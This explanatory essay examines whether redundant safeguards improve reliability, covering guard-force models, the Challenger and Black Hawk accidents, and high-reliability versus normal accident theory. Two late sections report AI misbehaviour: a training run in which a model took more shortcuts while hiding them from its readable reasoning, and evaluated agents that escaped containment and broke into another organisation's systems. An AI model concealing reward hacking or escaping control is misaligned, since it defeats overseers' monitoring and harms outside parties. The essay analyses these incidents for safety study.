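In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), a reply published alongside Sagan's article, Harvard nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn accepted this arithmetic but doubted that the danger grows with it. He pointed out that a single traitor among five guards facing three attackers could decide the fight, but one among 20 probably could not. A larger force can also have guards work in pairs wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Sagan's engine formula leaves out both effects, because an engine explosion is just as destructive with four engines as with two, and engines cannot monitor each other.

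Insiders are a serious danger. *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research center, reports a later finding by Sagan and Bunn that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. But insiders include scientists and other staff as well as guards, and the finding doesn't show how the danger changes as a guard force grows.

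### Guards who rely on each other

Engineers usually duplicate objects, such as pumps, that are, as Sagan put it, "unaware of each other's existence". Guards know about their colleagues, so adding one can change how all the others behave and may make them lazy. Psychologists have documented a similar pattern, the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present.

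Sagan's model of shirking starts with one guard who has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack. Each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so two guards are each 60 percent effective and three are each 45 percent effective. The attack succeeds only if every guard fails, so two guards together have a 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent, chance of stopping it. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero.

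Bunn kept the starting point but changed the rule. In his version each new guard *multiplies* everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95 if shirking is mild:

| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

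With a multiplier of 0.85, protection peaks at just under 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly, to about 70 percent with 15. Bunn thought a multiplier more plausible than a subtraction, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not believe that effectiveness falls to zero at six. That is reasonable, although managers who had never measured shirking might not notice it. With either of Bunn's multipliers, protection still falls if the force grows large enough, so he mainly disputed where the peak lies.

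He also described a model in which guards become more effective when there are more of them. Some guards at American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but guards who expect to win have more reason to stay. In this model, a lone guard is 10 percent effective, and nine guards provide almost 100 percent protection.

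Nobody has measured which curve is right. Bunn wrote that no public data existed on the strength of these effects, and that the curve probably differs between sites and cultures. He suggested measuring the effects in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, but acknowledged that the guards know they are being watched, which makes shirking less likely. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a transcript of a panel discussion, Sagan recalls that the exchange made both men realize how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

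The economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability* predicts when shirking should matter most. It assumes that watching for trouble takes effort and that each member of a team chooses how much to make. Everyone relaxes when the team grows. If relaxing slightly saves people a lot of effort, they relax only slightly, and the larger team is no less reliable. If it saves them little, they relax a great deal, and the larger team can be less reliable.

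Both Sagan's calculations and Bunn's assume that any one guard could stop the attack alone. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* reports that Apostolakis, another respondent to the article, doubted that guards count as redundancy, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. If stopping four attackers takes four guards, none of the four is a backup. Bunn made a related objection to measuring protection as a percentage against a fixed threat. If a site is already safe from three attackers, extra guards add little protection against three, but they may add a good deal against ten.

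### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied that he saw two helicopters, without saying whose they were, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation.

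An AWACS plane, a flying radar station, was supervising the area with a team of controllers and senior officers aboard. Some of them had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier that morning, yet nobody warned the fighters. Scott Snook, an army officer who wrote a book about the accident, attributed this partly to diffuse responsibility, since so many people on the plane could keep track of the helicopters that no one in particular was doing it.

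The case shows that a well-trained military crew can behave as Sagan feared. It is weaker evidence that extra people made the system less reliable, because the accident had other causes. For example, the helicopters were on a different radio frequency from the fighters and were transmitting the wrong identification code for the area. A smaller crew might have divided the work more clearly, or it might have lost track of the helicopters sooner.

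### The second O-ring

Overcompensation can cancel or reverse the benefit of a safeguard that works perfectly. If better brakes halve the risk of each mile, a driver who covers twice as many miles faces the same total risk as before, and one who drives even farther faces more. Sagan gave an example of such a reversal, citing research that childproof caps on aspirin bottles had increased poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away in the medicine cabinet.

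His main case was the space shuttle *Challenger*. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned against launching in the cold. They feared that a rubber seal called an O-ring would be too stiff to close a joint in time. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup. Thiokol's four senior managers favored a delay, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. One manager later explained that if the first ring was slow, "the secondary O-ring would seat". The next day, the cold stiffened both rings, hot gas escaped through the joint, and the shuttle was destroyed.

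The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the decision differently. In her account, NASA had gradually come to accept risky conditions as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Its procedures required engineering data to support a warning, and the engineers did not have enough. Managers who wanted to keep the risk low followed the rules and approved the launch. Sagan replied that this did not explain why people followed the rules so readily that night. They could have demanded more data or waited for the warmer weather expected that afternoon. He thought they felt no need to because they trusted the backup.

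The two explanations fit together better than Sagan allowed. Faith in the second ring may be one reason the engineers' warning failed to meet NASA's standard of proof, and Sagan took some of his best testimony from Vaughan's book. The testimony supports him on one point, since the reminder about the second ring came just before the managers changed their minds. But it cannot show that they would have waited if the joint had only one ring.

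The accident also required a fault that affected both rings. If the cold had affected only the first ring, the second would probably have sealed the joint, and the managers' confidence would have been justified. They took the extra risk because they treated the rings as independent.

### Simulating all three

Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's mechanisms on a computer, first separately and then together. The simulation begins with eight guards where ten are needed. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire until security seems adequate. With no other effects, security settles at the desired level.

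Common-mode failure made the policy backfire. In this part of the model, any guard may be an infiltrator, and infiltration becomes more likely once there are more guards than managers can properly supervise. Security improves at first but starts to fall before it reaches its target. Managers respond by hiring more guards, which makes supervision worse and lets in more infiltrators, and this continues until they reach the limit of their budget.

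Shirking alone wasted effort but caused no lasting decline. It did make the infiltration problem worse, because managers hired more people to make up for the lost effort. The absence of a lasting decline depends on an assumption that individual effectiveness never falls below 55 percent. At that minimum, twice the normal number of guards provides about 1.1 times the normal strength, so hiring enough people can always make up for shirking. Sagan's model has no such minimum, so it can reach zero.

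Overcompensation alone did not make redundancy backfire either. Managers who felt secure opened more hazardous sites, but they cut back when security fell, and the two responses kept the system near its target. Over a longer period, though, overcompensation did do damage when combined with infiltration. Even when the terrorists started out weak, managers kept adding sites until no margin was left, and infiltration then reduced security. The *Challenger* accident was similar in that trust in a backup used up the margin and a shared fault caused the loss.

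The simulated managers can correct their mistakes because they see security declining month by month. A shuttle crew or a nuclear site may get no such warning before the first disaster, so the model probably understates the severity of overcompensation. It contains no data from real guard forces, and its results only show what follows from its assumptions. Its most useful result is that security reached the target and stayed there when managers expanded their ability to supervise guards along with the number of guards.

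### Shared and added faults in AI safety

AI developers also combine safeguards in the hope that one will work if another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions in which they might fail. Three techniques that are easy to apply to current models, including training on human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if a model behaved well in training but differently in new situations, and a shared fault like this limits the value of backups. The comparison is based on theory, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

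A training run at Google is closer to the exploding engine. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, which people can read to check what the model is doing. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share taken without any mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26 percent, and the run was small and separate from any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty's direct pressure on the reasoning, open mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

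The penalty was meant as a safeguard, but it damaged another safeguard, the ability to read the model's reasoning. Google did not present this as redundancy backfiring, and the comparison with Sagan's engines is only an analogy.

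## The dispute with high-reliability theorists

High-reliability theorists first studied organizations where overlapping people and equipment seemed to work. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying hazardous organizations that had few accidents in 1984. They were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin. Their main cases were an electricity grid, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

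Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported on the carriers, which they considered the most extreme of the three. They followed two ships, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, through training and across the Pacific. The crews launched and landed jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs, and many of the sailors were about 20 years old and new to the work.

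### How a carrier catches a plane

A landing plane lowers a hook to catch one of four cables stretched across the deck. Each cable runs to a braking engine below, which sailors set by hand for the plane's weight and speed. If they set it for a heavier plane, the cable can tear the hook out, and if they set it for a lighter one, the plane can roll off the deck into the sea.

The crew relies mainly on people to guard against a wrong setting. The four engines are in different compartments and have separate teams, so a single mistake can affect all four only if it comes from the control tower, which has its own further checks. Sailors repeat the settings to two other stations, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners know how the routine should sound and react almost at once when something doesn't fit, even though they hardly follow the words.

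If Sagan is right about social shirking, a dozen listeners should relax and leave the checking to each other. Rochlin and colleagues saw no sign of this, though they did not measure it. One possible reason is that the same exchange takes place at every landing, so each listener knows exactly what to expect. The crew of the radar plane in the Black Hawk shootdown had no such routine for keeping track of the helicopters.

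In April 1987 the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th landing. That meant about a million engine settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew members estimated that there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years, and the researchers estimated a rate of about one per million settings. At that rate, a ship has about a 37 percent chance of completing a million settings without a serious error, so the *Enterprise*'s clean record was not unusual for the fleet.

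The low rate is not enough to work out how much the checks contributed. If sailors make a mistake once in 1,000 settings and the checks catch all but one in 1,000 of those mistakes, one error per million settings goes uncorrected. The rate is the same if sailors make a mistake once in 100,000 settings and the checks catch nine out of ten. The Navy did not document errors that were corrected in time, so nobody could tell which case was closer to the truth.

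### A crew that never stops training

Half of a carrier's officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues expected this to harm safety but concluded that it helped. Nearly everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another, and newcomers questioned habits that long-serving petty officers then had to defend. The researchers thought a more stable workforce might have grown complacent.

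Much of the learning came from past mistakes. The Navy's flight manuals recorded actions that had ended badly, and sailors who moved between ships carried stories of accidents and near misses. The psychologist Karl Weick argued that such stories, together with imagination and simulation, let these organizations learn without suffering each accident themselves.

Tradition can also preserve habits that no longer serve a purpose. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, describes an inspecting officer who asked about an odd step in a gun drill that nobody could explain. A veteran of the First World War eventually recognized it as holding the horses. The book suggests that high-reliability organizations probably have obsolete routines too.

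The best evidence that training mattered came from a carrier whose preparation the Navy cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, according to Rochlin and colleagues. They also described the Navy as reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready until the problem was serious. These observations support the claim that practice keeps a carrier safe, but they also support Sagan's view that safety competes with other goals, even in organizations that high-reliability theorists admired.

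### Who decides when something goes wrong

Perrow's main argument against relying on better management was that tight coupling requires decisions to be made centrally, while complexity requires people on the spot to make them. He found that risky systems were usually too centralized, because designers and managers prefer to keep control at the center. In 2001 Perrow still saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

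High-reliability theorists replied that good organizations switch between centralized and decentralized control. An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but its officers plan the next day's flights by arguing continually across units and go to a superior only when they are stuck. On the flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority, and the duty, to stop operations on seeing a danger. Officers may later question the decision, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong. One senior officer described these arrangements as "overlays" that the crew placed on the formal hierarchy at different times.

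La Porte and Paula Consolini developed this argument in a 1991 article, "Working in Practice but Not in Theory". In high-reliability organizations, anyone who notices a problem is responsible for it until they solve it or someone better able to solve it takes over. Weick added that shared training and culture lead people to respond uniformly without waiting for orders, which preserves some benefits of central control.

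In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) found the flight-deck example too easy a case. They pointed out that a junior sailor can only abort a landing, and that the rules for doing so are fairly simple. Aborting is also usually safe, because the pilot can fly around and try again. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such option. Even after the reactor had shut down, they had to choose between adding water and holding it back.

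Local decisions can also conflict. Dulac and colleagues cite the 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, Belgium, where the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbor, cargo, passengers, timetable and operation did not know how their decisions affected one another. Each decision could look reasonable by itself. Giving every group more freedom to act would not have helped unless someone could see how the decisions interacted.

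Switching therefore solves Perrow's dilemma when people at the scene have a simple, safe way to stop. It helps much less when stopping is impossible or when the safe action depends on facts that only someone elsewhere knows.

### The 1994 exchange

Sagan's book led the two camps to argue directly in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. La Porte titled his comments "A Strawman Speaks Up", a clear sign that he thought Sagan had misrepresented high-reliability theory. Perrow welcomed the book and subtitled his article "The Enhancement of a Theory of Accidents", presenting Sagan's work as an addition to his own. Sagan called his contribution "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability".

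The Berkeley researchers who did the fieldwork were never optimistic about hazardous organizations in general, and they were less confident than the optimist in Sagan's table. In 1987 they wrote that the idea of accidents as normal seemed "as well grounded in experience as in theory", and presented their cases as a small group of exceptions. La Porte's 1996 article on high-reliability organizations was subtitled "Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk". In *How to Hunt a Very Reliable Organization* (2011), Rochlin looked back on the work and used the term "reliability-seeking", which describes an organization's aim without implying that it succeeds.

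The Berkeley group accepted that most such organizations would eventually fail, and Perrow accepted that good management and training help. They still disagreed about how much a good organization can achieve when the system itself is complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow also later acknowledged that Sagan had identified two matters his original theory needed to emphasize more: the limits on what people can know and work out, and the interests of groups within an organization. Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that this was a larger change than Perrow admitted, because adding interests and power replaces the theory instead of expanding it.

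Hopkins has a point, because groups protect their interests in simple organizations too. If interests explain why accidents keep happening, changing what people gain or lose by reporting a danger should help. On the carriers, a sailor who wrongly stopped a landing had nothing to fear, whereas Sagan found that people in the nuclear forces hid errors because they expected blame.

Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, tried to connect the two theories, but the dispute continued. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) concluded that the two sides had "talked around each other". Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, described the core arguments as "remarkably stable", a sign that the issues were still unresolved.

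### Were the carriers a fair test?

Dulac and colleagues argued that the Berkeley researchers had studied the wrong kind of system to challenge Perrow. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector can affect another, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can likewise delay landings or divert planes. If these systems are loosely coupled, Perrow's theory would predict their safety.

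The three engineers also denied that carriers were interactively complex. They quoted La Porte and Consolini's statement that such organizations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", and treated this as perfect knowledge. But people can know the equipment well without knowing how the whole ship will behave. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that nobody could know the content and order of every task needed to operate the aircraft. One of these researchers tried arranging planes on a model of the deck and jammed it so badly that a real crew would have had to push a plane overboard.

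The argument about coupling is stronger, although the amount of slack varies. A plane can wait or go elsewhere unless it is low on fuel and far from land. Dulac and colleagues noted that the researchers had watched carriers in peacetime, when commanders could cancel flights in bad weather, and suspected that combat would make carriers less safe. One of their examples was the grounding of the *Enterprise*, but Rochlin and colleagues reported that the ship had struck a rock off San Diego, possibly in part because the Navy had combined two exercises into one. The grounding is therefore evidence about an overloaded peacetime schedule rather than combat.

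The two groups also disagreed about what counts as a good record. Roberts called an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues replied that almost any hazardous organization could meet this standard, because people can imagine a failure at every moment. They preferred to compare accident rates for a given activity over a given period, and wrote that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate by that measure.

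Carrier aviation has nevertheless become much safer. Flight Safety Australia cites Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are counts for all naval aircraft, not rates for carrier landings. The Navy also changed its ships over this period, adding angled flight decks, better landing lights and radar control of approaches. Good organization and better design may each explain some of the improvement, but the contribution of each can't be determined from the totals.

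A good record on the flight deck is little evidence of how reliable the rest of the Navy is. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the original studies covered units that did not necessarily represent the larger organizations they belonged to.

### Removing hazards instead of guarding against them

Dulac and colleagues thought Perrow was too pessimistic because they believed he had considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agreed that backups add complexity, but argued that the most effective safety measures often reduce it. Designers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that do not need to interact, or shape two connectors so that a worker cannot join the wrong wires. None of these measures requires a designer to predict every possible accident.

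This is good engineering advice, but in 2001 Perrow gave much of it himself when he accepted redesign as an option. He wrote that almost all systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled had since moved away from one or both. The claim that he saw no remedy except redundancy is therefore wrong about his later work. Dulac and colleagues acknowledged that his two properties point toward safer designs.

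The main disagreement is about how much performance or efficiency is lost with a simpler design. Dulac and colleagues wrote that simpler designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals with some loss. Perrow expected the loss to be larger. He gave the example of Canada's CANDU reactors, which he said were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. American companies had instead enlarged a small naval reactor design to produce cheaper power. Neither side offered figures showing how often a safer design is worth the loss.

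The engineers' criticism does change what "inevitable" should mean. Perrow's theory is about systems with a particular design. It does not show that an activity such as generating nuclear power must lead to serious accidents, because a country could continue the activity with a different design.

Dulac and colleagues also extended the theory to accidents in which nothing breaks. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, its sensors produced a brief signal that the software treated as a landing. The software shut off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had worked as their designers specified. More reliable parts would not have prevented the crash, and an identical backup computer would have shut off the engines too. Perrow defined normal accidents as the result of several failures, but this crash fits his broader concern about interactions that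 designers overlook.

### Trying to measure the theory

In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Frederick Wolf, a researcher at Pacific Lutheran University in Washington state, noted that there had been very few tests of the theory since Perrow's book appeared. He attempted a statistical test in an industry that Perrow had classed as complex and tightly coupled. Such a test needs scores for complexity and coupling and a record of accidents.

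Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American petroleum refineries from 1993 to 1997. He measured the availability of resources, which is related to coupling because spare resources provide slack. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (*p* = .01). If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least that strong in about one in a hundred such samples.

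The result agrees with Perrow, but "validated" is too strong. A refinery with more resources can also afford better training, maintenance and management, so high-reliability theory predicts the same relationship. A test could separate the theories by comparing plants with equally good management but different designs, or with similar designs but different management.

Serious accidents are also too rare to study with a sample of this size. Seventy refineries over five years provide 350 refinery-years. If each refinery had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident per year, the expected number in the whole sample would be about 0.35. Researchers therefore have to study more common problems, most of which are probably ordinary component failures. A refinery might have few of these and still be vulnerable to the unusual combinations of failures that Perrow had in mind.

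Complexity is even harder to score, because the interactions that matter are those nobody has foreseen, and an engineer who inspects a plant before an accident will miss some of them. After an accident, investigators can trace the interaction, so the plant looks complex. Anyone who scores plants while knowing which ones had accidents may therefore give those plants higher scores and create the relationship between complexity and accidents that the theory predicts.

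Hopkins complained that the theory's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear what the theory covers, and experts' inconsistent classifications support him. Rochlin and colleagues described aircraft carriers as tightly coupled, while Dulac and colleagues called them loosely coupled. In 1987 the Berkeley group listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as normal accidents, but Perrow later excluded both. In a 2001 article, he listed air traffic control among complex, tightly coupled systems, then said that new rules had loosened its coupling somewhat.

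A fairer test would ask several engineers to score designs separately, without seeing the accident records. If their scores differed widely, the theory would need clearer definitions before anyone could test it. If the scores were similar, researchers could check whether they predicted later accidents better than measures of management did.

### Organizational drift at AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this literature to companies that build advanced AI. They rely most on Vaughan's explanation of the *Challenger* launch, in which people gradually come to accept risky practices because nothing has gone wrong yet. After studying *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they identify four pressures that they believe also affect AI developers:

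- **Pressure to produce.** Competition makes a safety test that could delay a release look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove their case.
- **False assurance from past success.** Each model released without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately, so a warning may not reach the people who decide on a release.
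- **Weak independent oversight.** Developers write, carry out and enforce many of the rules that are meant to restrain them.

Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical. AI agents that the company was evaluating escaped their containment and broke into another organization's live systems. The incident shows that an important safeguard failed, but the theory of drift also requires that earlier successes led staff to weaken the safeguard, and the incident does not show that.

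The three historical cases have a similar limit, since all of them ended in disaster. Perrow had warned that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works, not how often it leads to failure. But they conclude that AI developers are predisposed to drift toward failure, which is a claim about likelihood. Studies of organizations that faced similar pressures and stayed safe, such as the carriers, would provide part of the missing comparison.

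Several of their recommendations resemble what the Berkeley researchers saw at sea. Safety teams would have the power to stop a release, and managers under pressure to ship could not overrule them. Managers would have to answer objections in writing, and staff could report incidents anonymously without fear of blame. Barkett and colleagues also want outside investigators independent of both the companies and their regulators.

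The power to stop would be harder to protect at an AI company than on a flight deck. An aborted landing usually causes a delay of a few minutes, and everyone aboard wants to avoid a crash. A delayed release may set a company back weeks while its competitors continue, so its managers have a stronger reason to discourage people from using that power.
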